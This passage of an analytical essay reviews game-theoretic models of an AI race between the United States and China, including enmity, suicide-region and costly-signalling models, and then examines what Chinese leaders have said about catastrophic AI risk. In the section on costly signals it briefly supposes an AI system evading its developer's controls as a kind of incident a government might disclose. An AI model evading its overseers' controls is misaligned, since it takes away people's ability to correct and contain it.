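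Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma and call the race a "trust dilemma". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) keeps the prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe, on the grounds that defeat is an immediate danger and misalignment a prospective one. Adding beliefs about the rival's concern about catastrophe would change nothing in this model, because catastrophe has no effect on security in it.

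### When teams know each other's strength

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

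Less enmity always makes this race safer, because teams have less to lose by coming second. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also assumes that defeat is as bad as catastrophe, and says this assumption is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. But in that paper, making defeat less bad could make racing more tempting, especially when catastrophe is unlikely, because a state that raced and lost would suffer less.

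Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody's known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

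Information about capabilities increases the danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting safety will benefit them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses s = 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

The teams are uncertain only about capability. They all agree on how bad a disaster would be, and no team doubts that the others agree, so the belief that a rival is reckless has to be added to the model. When the two teams in the top row of the table know nobody's capability, both take full precautions in equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its choice alone. If each team instead falsely believes that the other dismisses the danger and takes no precautions, it puts its own chance of winning at (2 − s)²/8,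 where s is its level of precautions. Since it gets nothing unless it wins safely, it chooses s = 2/3, which maximizes s × (2 − s)²/8. The chance of disaster therefore rises from zero to one in three.

This addition gives the misperception view some support in the standard model, because the error alone creates all of the danger. The effect is more gradual than in the invented example, because a suspicious team can cut a third of its precautions rather than all of them.

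Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best performer always wins and added a measure of "decisiveness", which is how reliably a small lead in performance leads to victory. When progress depends heavily on luck, cutting safety does little to improve a competitor's chance of winning. When it doesn't, even a tiny lead improves that chance a lot, and the race becomes more dangerous under most conditions.

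They found that revealing capabilities leads two states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but leads both to cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. In the case they plotted, with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the reduction in competition outweighs the cuts to safety.

The paper illustrates this with Cold War cases. In the missile gap, the United States couldn't check Soviet strength and built faster, whereas Sputnik was public proof that the two countries were close, and the space race followed. The missile case fits the model rather loosely, because the danger came from having more missiles, not from skipping precautions while developing them. The atomic bomb is a better example. American fear of a German bomb helped push the project on while some of its physicists still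 worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. The Americans had misjudged what a rival could do, and the model is mostly about such mistakes.

In one extension, though, states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding one, since democracies tend to take more care to reduce casualties in war. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than it would against another democracy, in response to the autocracy's corner-cutting. A belief that China is reckless could make the United States less careful in the same way. But Emery-Xu and colleagues don't consider what happens if the democracy is wrong about its rival, so that error would have to be added to the model. Their assumption about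 autocracies is also close to the disputed belief that China is reckless, and evidence about casualties in war doesn't settle how Chinese leaders see the loss of control of AI. In their conclusion, they suggest a related extension in which a state doesn't believe the race is decisive but cuts safety because it thinks its rival does.

### Pausing out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, quantifies the conditions for a mutual pause. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In the model, each of two states chooses between pausing and racing to superintelligence. If a state that paused wins, its system is safe. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and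 colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. C is the harm from catastrophe relative to the gain from winning safely, and corresponds to L above. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. The parameter σ represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

Each state has two thresholds. Write q for its chance of losing if both states make the same choice, and B for 0.15/σ. The state pauses in response to a pause if

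C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1

and it pauses even if its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1

For two equally capable states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Preemption. Above 8.9 both pause, which they call Safe Harmony. Between the thresholds, each state wants to do what the other does, which they call Trust. Their fourth world, Subversion, requires a gap in capability, with the leader pausing and the laggard racing. More uncertainty about the technology lowers both thresholds. At σ = 0.2 they are about 0.8 and 2.2, so a state with C = 4 would pause whatever it thought of its rival.

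Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective cost that is the same for both states, and they leave differing beliefs about it for future work. Their thresholds show what effect such beliefs would have. Suppose both states put C at 4 but each thinks the other puts it at 1. Each then expects the other to race regardless, and since 4 is below the 8.9 threshold, each races too. The chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 15 percent.

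The world of Trust is so wide at σ = 0.1 partly because joining a race adds little risk. A state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is already about 12 percent. A second racer raises it only to 15 percent. If the loser's system were dangerous too, the upper threshold would be lower, and suspicion would matter less.

The size of a state's lead also matters a lot. If W = 1 and σ = 0.1 again, and the leader would win 88 percent of races in which both sides made the same choice, the formulas imply that it pauses whatever the laggard does once C passes about 1.4, because it would still win 62 percent of the time if it paused and the laggard raced. The laggard pauses in response to a pause only if its C is above 3.6, and pauses while the leader races only if its C is above 16. On these numbers, a worried leader has little reason to race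 even if it is convinced that the laggard is reckless, while a worried laggard's choice depends heavily on what it thinks of the leader. If the United States is far enough ahead, China's beliefs about America could therefore matter more than America's beliefs about China. But no one knows how a lead of six or seven months translates into a chance of winning.

A laggard's behavior is also poor evidence of its attitude to catastrophe. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races for risky technologies, a laggard close behind a hostile leader is willing to cut corners to gamble for advantage. In a laboratory race game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players also responded to their position in the race. An American who sees a Chinese lab skip precautions may therefore be seeing the effect of being behind.

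Roussel and colleagues think that C is rising in people's minds, and they cite open letters, polls, an order by President Biden and the network of AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. It is little help in judging how China's leaders see the danger, and even less in judging what either government thinks the other believes. A mutual pause in the world of Trust depends both on how each government sees the danger and on what it thinks the other believes.

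Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, leave out misperception in a similar way. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived cost of AGI exceeds the advantage of developing it first. But Abraham, Kavner and Moon assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks in the same way, so neither can misjudge the other's concern. They do say that coordination has to rest on "common knowledge" of the global risks. In game theory this means that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, a much stronger condition than both sides being worried. Root (2026), also writing for RAND, finds in *Equilibrium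 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

The best formal argument that correct beliefs would not help comes from a paper that David Tan, a finance scholar, first posted in December 2025. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that are already racing and could each deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of AGI, I the cost of building it, D the cost of a catastrophe and π the chance that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

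- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, regardless of the size of D. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because states there deploy a system from which they expect a net loss.

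If, for illustration, π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000, a state wants to lead once V passes 12.5, although it expects a loss unless V is above 262.5. Doubling D raises the upper figure to 512.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of cases in which states knowingly run the risk. Two governments could both be terrified of a catastrophe, know this about each other, and still deploy.

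The result depends on the assumption that a disaster would hurt the follower as much as the leader. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) instead assumes that only the risk-takers lose their benefits in a disaster, so a careful player can hope that a reckless rival will eliminate itself from the race. Tan's assumption that both would suffer equally seems to fit misaligned superintelligence better.

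Tan's other important assumption, that a state can lead or follow but can't stay in a world where nobody deploys, is harder to accept. He notes that his model, unlike that of Abraham and colleagues, treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. The belief that the rival will accelerate is therefore built into the game.

Suppose V is 100 and a state can deploy or wait, but must choose without knowing what its rival will do. Deploying brings −130. Waiting brings −200 if the rival deploys and 0 if the rival also waits. The state should therefore deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 65 percent likely to deploy. As with the 0.68 threshold in the invented example, beliefs about the rival can start or prevent a race in the suicide region too.

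In his discussion of monitoring, Tan writes that a state would stop rushing and weigh the full risk of catastrophe if it could be sure that its rival was unable to deploy for a long time. Near the end of the race, monitoring can have the opposite effect, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Someone who holds the incentives view could answer that even a worried rival might not wait, since near the end it has the same reason to rush. That seems right to me, and it means that a rival's assurances that it is worried would have to come early, or together with some way of checking what it is doing.

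Tan's preferred remedies don't depend on beliefs about the rival's concern. If the winner had to share the prize equally, the advantage of deploying first would disappear. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found a similar effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a promise to give away part of the winnings acts like a reduction in enmity. Each competitor would still have to believe that its rival would keep the promise after winning.

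### Believing that the rival is less safe

Tan's model does include one belief about the rival. If a state thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the catastrophe no longer cancels, and leading becomes more attractive by D times the difference between the two probabilities. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". With the numbers above, a state that gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 79 percent would deploy AGI that was worth nothing to it, to keep the rival from going first. The premium grows as the state's fear of catastrophe grows. Tan thinks several heads of AI companies reason this way, and names Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

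Cautious people are especially likely to act on the belief that a rival is reckless, and that belief can make them race the hardest. Removing it would not end the race in Tan's model. If the state learned that the two systems were equally safe, it would want to lead once V passed 12.5 instead of 0. That is still far below the 262.5 at which deployment made sense.

This is the closest any of these models comes to including beliefs about a rival's concern. The belief is about whether the rival's AI is safe, which is not quite the same, because a government worried about catastrophe can still build an unsafe system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes a state with private intentions, but these are about whether it would abuse a decisive lead.

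The distinction affects what kind of evidence could reassure a worried government. Evidence of how Chinese laboratories test their systems might refute Trump's claim that China has no guardrails, but proof that Chinese leaders are deeply worried about superintelligence would not. This is a point in favor of the exchange of safety practices that Sheehan proposes. But if the evidence showed that Chinese systems were less safe, the saviour premium would remain, and the Americans most afraid of catastrophe would have the most reason to race.

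## Models in which neither side knows how worried the other is

A government knows how much it fears an AI catastrophe but has to guess how much its rival does. The race models discussed so far mostly leave out this uncertainty by assuming that both sides weigh the danger equally and know that they do. Game theorists who study arms races and wars have a standard way to include it, which is to give each player a "type". In the two-state example, a state's type is L, how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Each player knows its own type but can only assign probabilities to the other's. It chooses the action with the best average result across the types it might face, given what each type would do.

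Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) set out the simplest version, with two types of player, in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. A "normal" player prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to be aggressive if the other is aggressive. A "bad" player is always aggressive. Normal players get 1 each if both hold back and 0 if both are aggressive. A normal player who is aggressive while the other holds back gets g, which is less than 1, and one who holds back while the other is aggressive loses l. Holding back is therefore worthwhile for a normal player only if the chance that the other is bad is at most (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). With g at 0.5 and l at 1, the limit is one in three.

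The two countries can avoid a race only if each one's suspicion of the other is below the limit. Suppose everyone knows that the United States is worried, but American officials think there is an even chance that China is dismissive. That is above the limit, so the United States races. Chinese officials expect this, so China races too, even if it is also worried.

### Suspicion without bias

Jervis thought spirals get worse because peaceful governments assume their rivals know they are peaceful. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, examines what would happen without that mistake. In its model, a state is either greedy or a "security seeker" that wants only to be safe. Each state also has private intelligence about its rival. This intelligence is right more often than wrong, and it makes the state either trusting or fearful. So a state doesn't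 know whether its rival is greedy or whether its rival thinks it is greedy. States can build arms and attack, and striking first brings an advantage.

In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, greedy states and fearful security seekers build arms, but trusting security seekers don't. Anyone who sees a state build should therefore become more suspicious of it, and Kydd concludes that build-ups provoke fear even when everyone is rational and unbiased.

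In an invented example about AI, an American analyst thinks there is a 25 percent chance that China is dismissive, a 25 percent chance that it is worried but afraid of the United States, and a 50 percent chance that it is worried and trusting. The first two kinds of China would hurry and the third would not. If the analyst then sees China hurry, the chance that it is dismissive correctly rises to 50 percent. An analyst who made the mistake Jervis described would put the chance at 100 percent, because they would overlook the possibility that China is worried but afraid.

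Growing suspicion between the two countries is therefore weak evidence that either has made an error. To establish an error, a researcher would have to show that the suspicion had grown more than the evidence justified.

Kydd himself came to argue, in a 2005 book, that tragic spirals, in which both sides want only security, probably make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. He blamed the Cold War mainly on a Soviet Union that may really have been expansionist. Applied to AI, his argument favors the view that each side judges the other about right, and that a rival that keeps looking reckless probably is reckless.

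### How a small doubt spreads

With only two types, a state that thinks its rival is probably worried can relax. With more types it may not be able to, and the two-state example shows why. If both racing brings a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a state races when it puts the chance that its rival will race above

(0.13L − 0.275)/(0.08L + 0.04)

Suppose each state believes that its rival is one of four types, with these probabilities:

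| L | Probability | Races if it puts the chance that the rival will race above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | (always races) |
| 2.5 | 20% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.68 |

A state with L = 1 races whatever happens, so the chance of meeting a racer is at least 25 percent. That is above the 21 percent needed to make a state with L = 2.5 race, so it races too. This raises the chance to 45 percent, which is enough to make a state with L = 3 race. The chance is then 70 percent, which is just enough to make a state with L = 4 race, so every state races.

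A state with L = 4 sees only a 25 percent chance that its rival is dismissive, far below the 68 percent that would be enough by itself to make it race. It races because it expects moderately worried rivals to race out of fear.

If a quarter of states really were dismissive, every belief in the example would be accurate, and the other three quarters would still race. Two governments could be right about how worried the other is on average and still race because of the doubt that remains. A gap between how worried a rival is and how worried people think it is on average is therefore not enough to support the misperception view. A survey of second-order beliefs should ask how likely the rival is to be dismissive as well as how worried it seems overall.

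If the share of dismissive states falls from 25 percent to 20 and the share with L = 4 rises to 35, a state with L = 2.5 that expects only dismissive rivals to race puts the chance of a race at 20 percent. This is slightly below its limit, so it holds back, as do the other states that aren't dismissive. If rivals actually come in these proportions, the overall risk of catastrophe is about 7 percent. But this outcome isn't guaranteed, because a state that expects everyone to race will still race. Two intermediate outcomes are also possible, in which the moderately worried states race and the most worried ones don't.

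The numbers are invented, and chosen so that when one type changes its choice, the next type does too. With a slightly different spread, the chain would stop partway. The example also assumes that both states have the same beliefs about the possible types and know that they do, which is a strong assumption to make about Washington and Beijing.

The most important assumption is that the states choose once and at the same time. If one chose first and the other could see what it did, the chain would break even with 25 percent dismissive. A state with L = 4 that went first would hold back unless it thought its rival more than 88 percent likely to be dismissive, since every other type would then hold back too. For a state with L = 2.5, the threshold is 74 percent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find in their own model that taking turns can make peace easier, provided the second player is unlikely to mistake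 restraint for aggression. That mistake is a real worry with AI, because a government can see that a rival has released a model but can't easily see how much testing came before.

The general version of the chain comes from Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. Two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building costs a state c, which only that state knows. The temptation to build against an unarmed rival is μ, and being unarmed against an armed one costs d. If p is the chance that the rival builds, a state builds when

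c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd

States with c below μ always build. They correspond to dismissive states in an AI race, while states with a high c correspond to worried ones, because worried states expect racing to do them more harm.

If μ = 0.1, d = 10 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, only one state in eighty always builds. But the chance of meeting one makes a few others build, which raises the share that builds to 2.8 percent. Each increase makes more states build, so the share rises to 4.7 percent, then 7.1, and after fourteen steps everyone builds. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens however small μ is, so long as F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of states with costs no higher than c. They call this the multiplier condition. Roughly, it means that at each step enough states are close to building that the latest increase makes more of them build.

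If nearly all states had high costs, or if each state were nearly certain of the other's costs, the condition would not hold and the chain could stop. Strong mutual uncertainty contributes more to the chain here than a widespread belief that the rival is reckless.

Baliga and Sjöström also assume that every state, however costly it finds weapons, would rather build than be the only one unarmed. In the AI example this isn't true of states with L above about 6.3, which hold back even if the rival is certain to race. If enough governments might be that worried, the chain could not run to the end. We can't use the model to determine whether any government is that worried, because that is a question about first-order beliefs.

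The chain can't start if everyone knows one side's costs. In the four-type example, suppose it became public that one government had L = 4. That government could hold back despite a 25 percent chance that its rival was dismissive, so every rival except a dismissive one could hold back too. One government might therefore be able to stop the race by proving how worried it is. This would fail if that government were more than 68 percent sure that its rival was dismissive.

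### Misread acts

In the models so far, each side is unsure of the other's motives but sees its acts correctly. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2014) studies what happens when a peaceful act can look hostile. Two groups take turns acting. The group whose turn it is sees only a signal of the other's last move and doesn't remember how the current conflict began. A hostile move always looks hostile, but a peaceful one also does with probability π. Each group has a small chance μ₀ of being a bad type that is always hostile, while normal groups want to match what the other does.

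A single misreading is enough to start a spiral. One group takes a good move for a bad one and responds with a bad move, and the other group responds to that. At first a bad signal is strong evidence that the other group is bad. As time passes it becomes weaker evidence, because there have been more occasions on which the quarrel could have started by accident. After t moves, a group that sees a bad signal puts the chance that the other is bad at

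μ₀ / (μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)^t))

When this falls below a certain level, the group risks a good move. If the other group is normal, the quarrel stops until one group misreads the other again.

Suppose that μ₀ is 20 percent, π is 5 percent, and a group will risk a good move once its suspicion is below 50 percent. One bad signal raises suspicion to 83 percent, and it falls below 50 percent at the sixth move. If π is only 1 percent, the first bad signal raises suspicion to 96 percent, and it doesn't fall below 50 percent until the 29th move. Rarer misreadings therefore make spirals less frequent but longer, because groups that seldom misread each other have good reason to trust a bad signal. Even as π approaches zero, the share of time that two normal groups spend in conflict doesn't shrink to zero.

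Kydd concludes that tragic spirals are rare, using a model in which the players meet once. Acemoglu and Wolitzky later disagreed, finding that his conclusion need not hold when the players meet repeatedly.

They also compare two kinds of misreading. If both sides can see how an act was read, two normal players eventually learn the truth about each other and settle into peace. If only the side that read the act knows, each may think the other started the trouble, and the conflict can become permanent. This is a reason to tell a rival how one has read its behavior. Suppose a Chinese company releases a poorly tested model and American officials take this as government policy. Telling Beijing so would at least let Chinese officials know what they have to explain, whereas if the Americans only sped up their own laboratories, Beijing would see haste with no apparent cause.

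The reassuring finding in *Cycles of Conflict*, that spirals end by themselves, applies poorly to AI. In that model, the groups lose something each turn they quarrel, but they always get another turn. If the United States and China skipped safety tests for twenty-nine rounds before a spiral ended, they might miss the test that would have prevented a catastrophe.

### Why words seldom settle it

A worried government can't prove its concern just by stating it, because a dismissive government that plans to race would also like its rival to slow down and can say the same thing without giving anything up. Kydd points out that an aggressive state would also readily make a concession that had no military value. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement with Britain that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one, and Baliga and Sjöström cite it as one of the treaties he never meant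 to keep.

They nevertheless found an odd way for cheap talk to prevent an arms race. The most peaceful states call themselves doves, and so do the most aggressive, which want their rivals unarmed. States in the middle call themselves hawks. If both sides say "hawk", neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the peaceful ones hold back and take the small risk that the other is lying. The middle states accept the hawkish label because they most want to know what the rival will do.

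This works because fear spreads through the middle states. Once they have identified themselves, a peaceful state that hears "dove" only has to worry about aggressive states that are lying. If those are rare enough, the chance of an arms race is close to zero.

Even here, the talk doesn't separate worried states from dismissive ones, since both say "dove". It also works only if dismissive states are rare. If a quarter of states are dismissive, as in the four-type example, a state with L = 4 would do better to call itself a hawk along with the middle states. Dismissive states would then call themselves hawks too, and the labels would carry no information. Official statements of concern about AI can therefore calm a rival that already thinks dismissiveness is unlikely, but they do little to persuade one that thinks it is common.

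Observers seem to give more weight to conduct than to statements. In *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) gave American think-tank staff and members of the public descriptions of an imaginary rising power's foreign aid and investment. Reassuring behavior generally lowered their sense of threat more than reassuring statements did, though statements helped when the behavior matched them.

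### Signals that a dismissive rival would not send

An act shows that a government is worried about AI catastrophe only if a worried government would do it and a dismissive one would not. The act has to hurt a dismissive government more than a worried one. Expense alone isn't enough, because a dismissive government with money could also pay for a large AI safety summit to get attention.

Holding back in an AI race hurts a less worried state more than a worried one. In the two-state example, a state with L = 1 loses 0.145 by holding back if its rival is careful and 0.265 if its rival races. A state with L = 4 loses only 0.115 if its rival races, and gains if its rival is careful, because it values the added safety. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) describes a similar condition for reassurance to work, which is that trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones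 to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The paper applies this idea to Mikhail Gorbachev, who pulled back from Europe in often unilateral steps that an expansionist leader would not have taken.

It is difficult to choose how large a signal to send. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe Kydd's model as a game with two rounds, the first usually less important than the second. Benign states get 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a rival that cooperates, while hostile states get 1 and 2. Both kinds get 0 if neither side cooperates and −1 if the rival exploits them. A hostile state will cooperate in the first round in order to cheat in the second if the first matters too little, and a benign state won't risk cooperating if it matters too much. Between these extremes, only benign states cooperate in the first round, which lets them recognize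 each other.

With these payoffs, if the chance t that the rival is benign is below one half, the first round has to be worth between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times as much as the second. That is between 40 and 67 percent of the second round's value when t is 20 percent, between 20 and 25 percent when t is 10 percent, and between 10 and 11 percent when t is 5 percent.

Kydd concluded from his model that benign states can always find a signal that works, however little they trust each other. That is correct, but when trust is low, the range of signals that work is so narrow that a government would have to know almost exactly how suspicious its rival was. Yoder and Haynes found that players in the laboratory cooperated less than the model predicts.

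Nobody has a tested list of costly signals for AI, but the model suggests that delaying the release of a finished AI system could be one. The developer would lose customers and perhaps its lead, which a developer that dismissed the risk would have no reason to give up. The signal is stronger if outsiders can tell that the system was ready, because a company may call a technical failure a safety delay. A company may also hold back the public release while using the system for its own research. A company's delay is some evidence of its own concern, but much weaker evidence of its government's concern unless the government ordered or paid for the delay.

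Inspection would probably reveal more about how worried a government is. A government that let foreign experts check how its largest data centers were being used would give up the chance to race in secret, which a dismissive government values much more than one that has no wish to race. But inspectors would also learn trade or military secrets that both kinds of government want to hide. If inspectors could check safety precautions without seeing those secrets, accepting inspection would mainly mean giving up the chance to race in secret, so a government's decision would be better evidence of how worried it was.

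Disclosing an incident, such as a system evading its developer's controls, requires a smaller sacrifice. It brings embarrassment and perhaps new regulation, and the details may help other laboratories avoid the same failure. A government that cared only about winning would usually hide the incident, as Soviet officials hid the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. But a company might publish a frightening incident to advertise how capable its system is, and a company that is legally required to report incidents shows only that it obeys the law. A rival can therefore learn most from disclosures that are voluntary, damaging to whoever makes them and useful to others.

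### The worried laggard

All this assumes that a worried state can safely send the signal. Realist critics of reassurance, whose argument Yoder and Haynes set out, call the difficulty the "Goldilocks problem": an insecure state may find restraint too dangerous even if it is benign, while a secure state can safely show restraint even if it is hostile. In AI, the insecure state is the one that is behind. If it delays a model, it may lose its last chance to catch up, so it releases the model despite its worry, and the leader sees the same behavior it would see from a rival that dismissed the risk.

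In Kydd's 1997 model, by contrast, weak states and states that stand to lose a lot from racing and war are especially likely to show good intentions by not building weapons. Perhaps a state too weak to win an arms race gives up little by staying out of one. That could describe a country years behind in AI, but it fits a country six or seven months behind much less well, since that country still has something to gain by hurrying.

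Even if the laggard holds back, its restraint may not persuade anyone, because a shortage of chips would look the same. Delay is therefore a better signal of concern from the United States than from China, at least while American laboratories have far more computing power.

A laggard could turn to inspection or disclosure, which don't depend on speed. But these would also show the leader how far behind the laggard is and where its weaknesses lie, and a leader that wanted to keep its advantage could exploit that information. The laggard could start with a smaller signal, as Kydd's model recommends. If its rival's trust is very low, though, the right signal may be so small that American officials dismiss it as a gesture any government would make.

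## What Chinese leaders and scientists say and do about catastrophic AI risk

Most of what outsiders know about Chinese concern comes from statements, and a government that dismisses the risk can promise human control of AI as easily as one that worries about it. Some statements still reveal more than others. A vice-premier addressing foreign executives has an obvious reason to sound responsible, more so than a professor who wrote in Chinese in 2015 about machines surpassing humans, which few people anywhere were asking about at the time.

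### What the leaders have said

Speaking about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Party's top leadership, said that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. He also warned against disorderly competition between countries. Trump had just returned to office, which made it a good time for China to present itself as the responsible power.

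In April 2025, Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. State media published a summary, most of which was about self-reliance in chips and software and the use of AI in industry. Xi's words carried more weight than Ding's did at Davos, because some officials have to build the systems Xi calls for. But the summary doesn't specify what the warnings would be about.

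In July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). Daily News' *Xi offers four observations on AI development governanance* (2026) lists openness and innovation first and risk awareness second, with the demand that AI stay "secure and controllable" and always under human control. CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) gave Chinese viewers a milder summary, saying that Xi had reflected on AI's immense opportunities and its governance challenges.

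When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to a report from the state news agency Xinhua carried by Global Times (2026). This is his clearest statement on the subject to an American president, but it is one sentence in a summary that also covers trade, drugs, migrants and telephone fraud.

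"Human control" is also ambiguous. A leader who promises it may be thinking of a superintelligence that resists its makers, or of a drone that picks its own targets. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that in March a defense ministry spokesman called for human control of weapons to avoid "technological runaway". He was answering a journalist's question about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. His answer was about who gives the order to fire, and it also criticized the United States.

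Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, raised different concerns about AI in a September 2026 text on threats to political and ideological security. He called for a "security barrier" around the technology, and EFE's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026) reports that he described it as a new field of rivalry between great powers. He wanted closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure, and both civilian and military uses. Someone worried about misalignment might want these measures, but so would someone worried about spies and dissidents.

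### The foreign ministry's answer

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for slowing AI development, a Reuters reporter raised his call at the Chinese foreign ministry's daily briefing. The answer from the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, is hard to classify, although some outlets soon reported that Beijing had rejected the idea.

According to Xinhua's Chinese report of the briefing, the reporter mentioned the call to slow down and then Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Guo replied that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance and served nobody's interests. He didn't mention a pause or say whether AI might escape human control.

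"Threat narratives" could mean talk of the threat from AI or talk of the threat from China. Readers came away with different impressions depending on which version they saw:

| Version | What the question was about | What Guo criticized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xinhua in Chinese | The slowdown, and the danger of a Chinese lead | "Threat narratives" |
| Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) | The slowdown | "Fear-mongering" |
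| Legal Daily, a Chinese newspaper | American companies calling China's AI a threat | "Threat narratives" |

In the English version, Guo seems to be mocking people who fear AI. In *Legal Daily*, he is defending China against an accusation, and the slowdown doesn't come up. By September 16, the Russian technology site iXBT was reporting that Beijing saw no reason for a pause, which Guo had not said.

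Guo was much more forthcoming on September 15, when a journalist asked how China assessed the risks of AI. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as saying that the speed of development made it important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control." He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) notes that the ministry posted the statement on its website. The statement is good evidence of the official line but not of Guo's own views, because part of it closely followed what Xi told the Politburo in 2025, when he listed the laws, policies, application norms and ethical rules that would keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

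The ministry therefore acknowledged the danger in general terms and did not endorse the American plan. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, a Korean account of that month's events, concludes that China objected less to limiting the speed of AI development than to an American company setting the limit. The terms would have bothered any Chinese government, because Amodei wanted the United States to slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed and to ban exports of advanced chips to China. *Global Times* commentaries accused him of protecting a monopoly. Even a government terrified of superintelligence might have turned down this offer, so the refusal is weak evidence of how worried Chinese leaders are.

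They may also be calm because they think China could recover from coming second. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by iXBT, says Beijing expects Chinese industry to catch up quickly even if the Americans get there first, as it did with electric cars and smartphones. Someone could believe this about the competition whatever they thought about the dangers of AI.

### One word for safety and security

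Chinese has one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. It can describe a machine that won't injure its operator or a state that its enemies can't overthrow. Among English speakers who work on AI, "safety" now usually suggests accidents and misalignment, while "security" suggests hackers, spies and hostile governments. A translator has to pick one each time, and English readers can't see that there was a choice.

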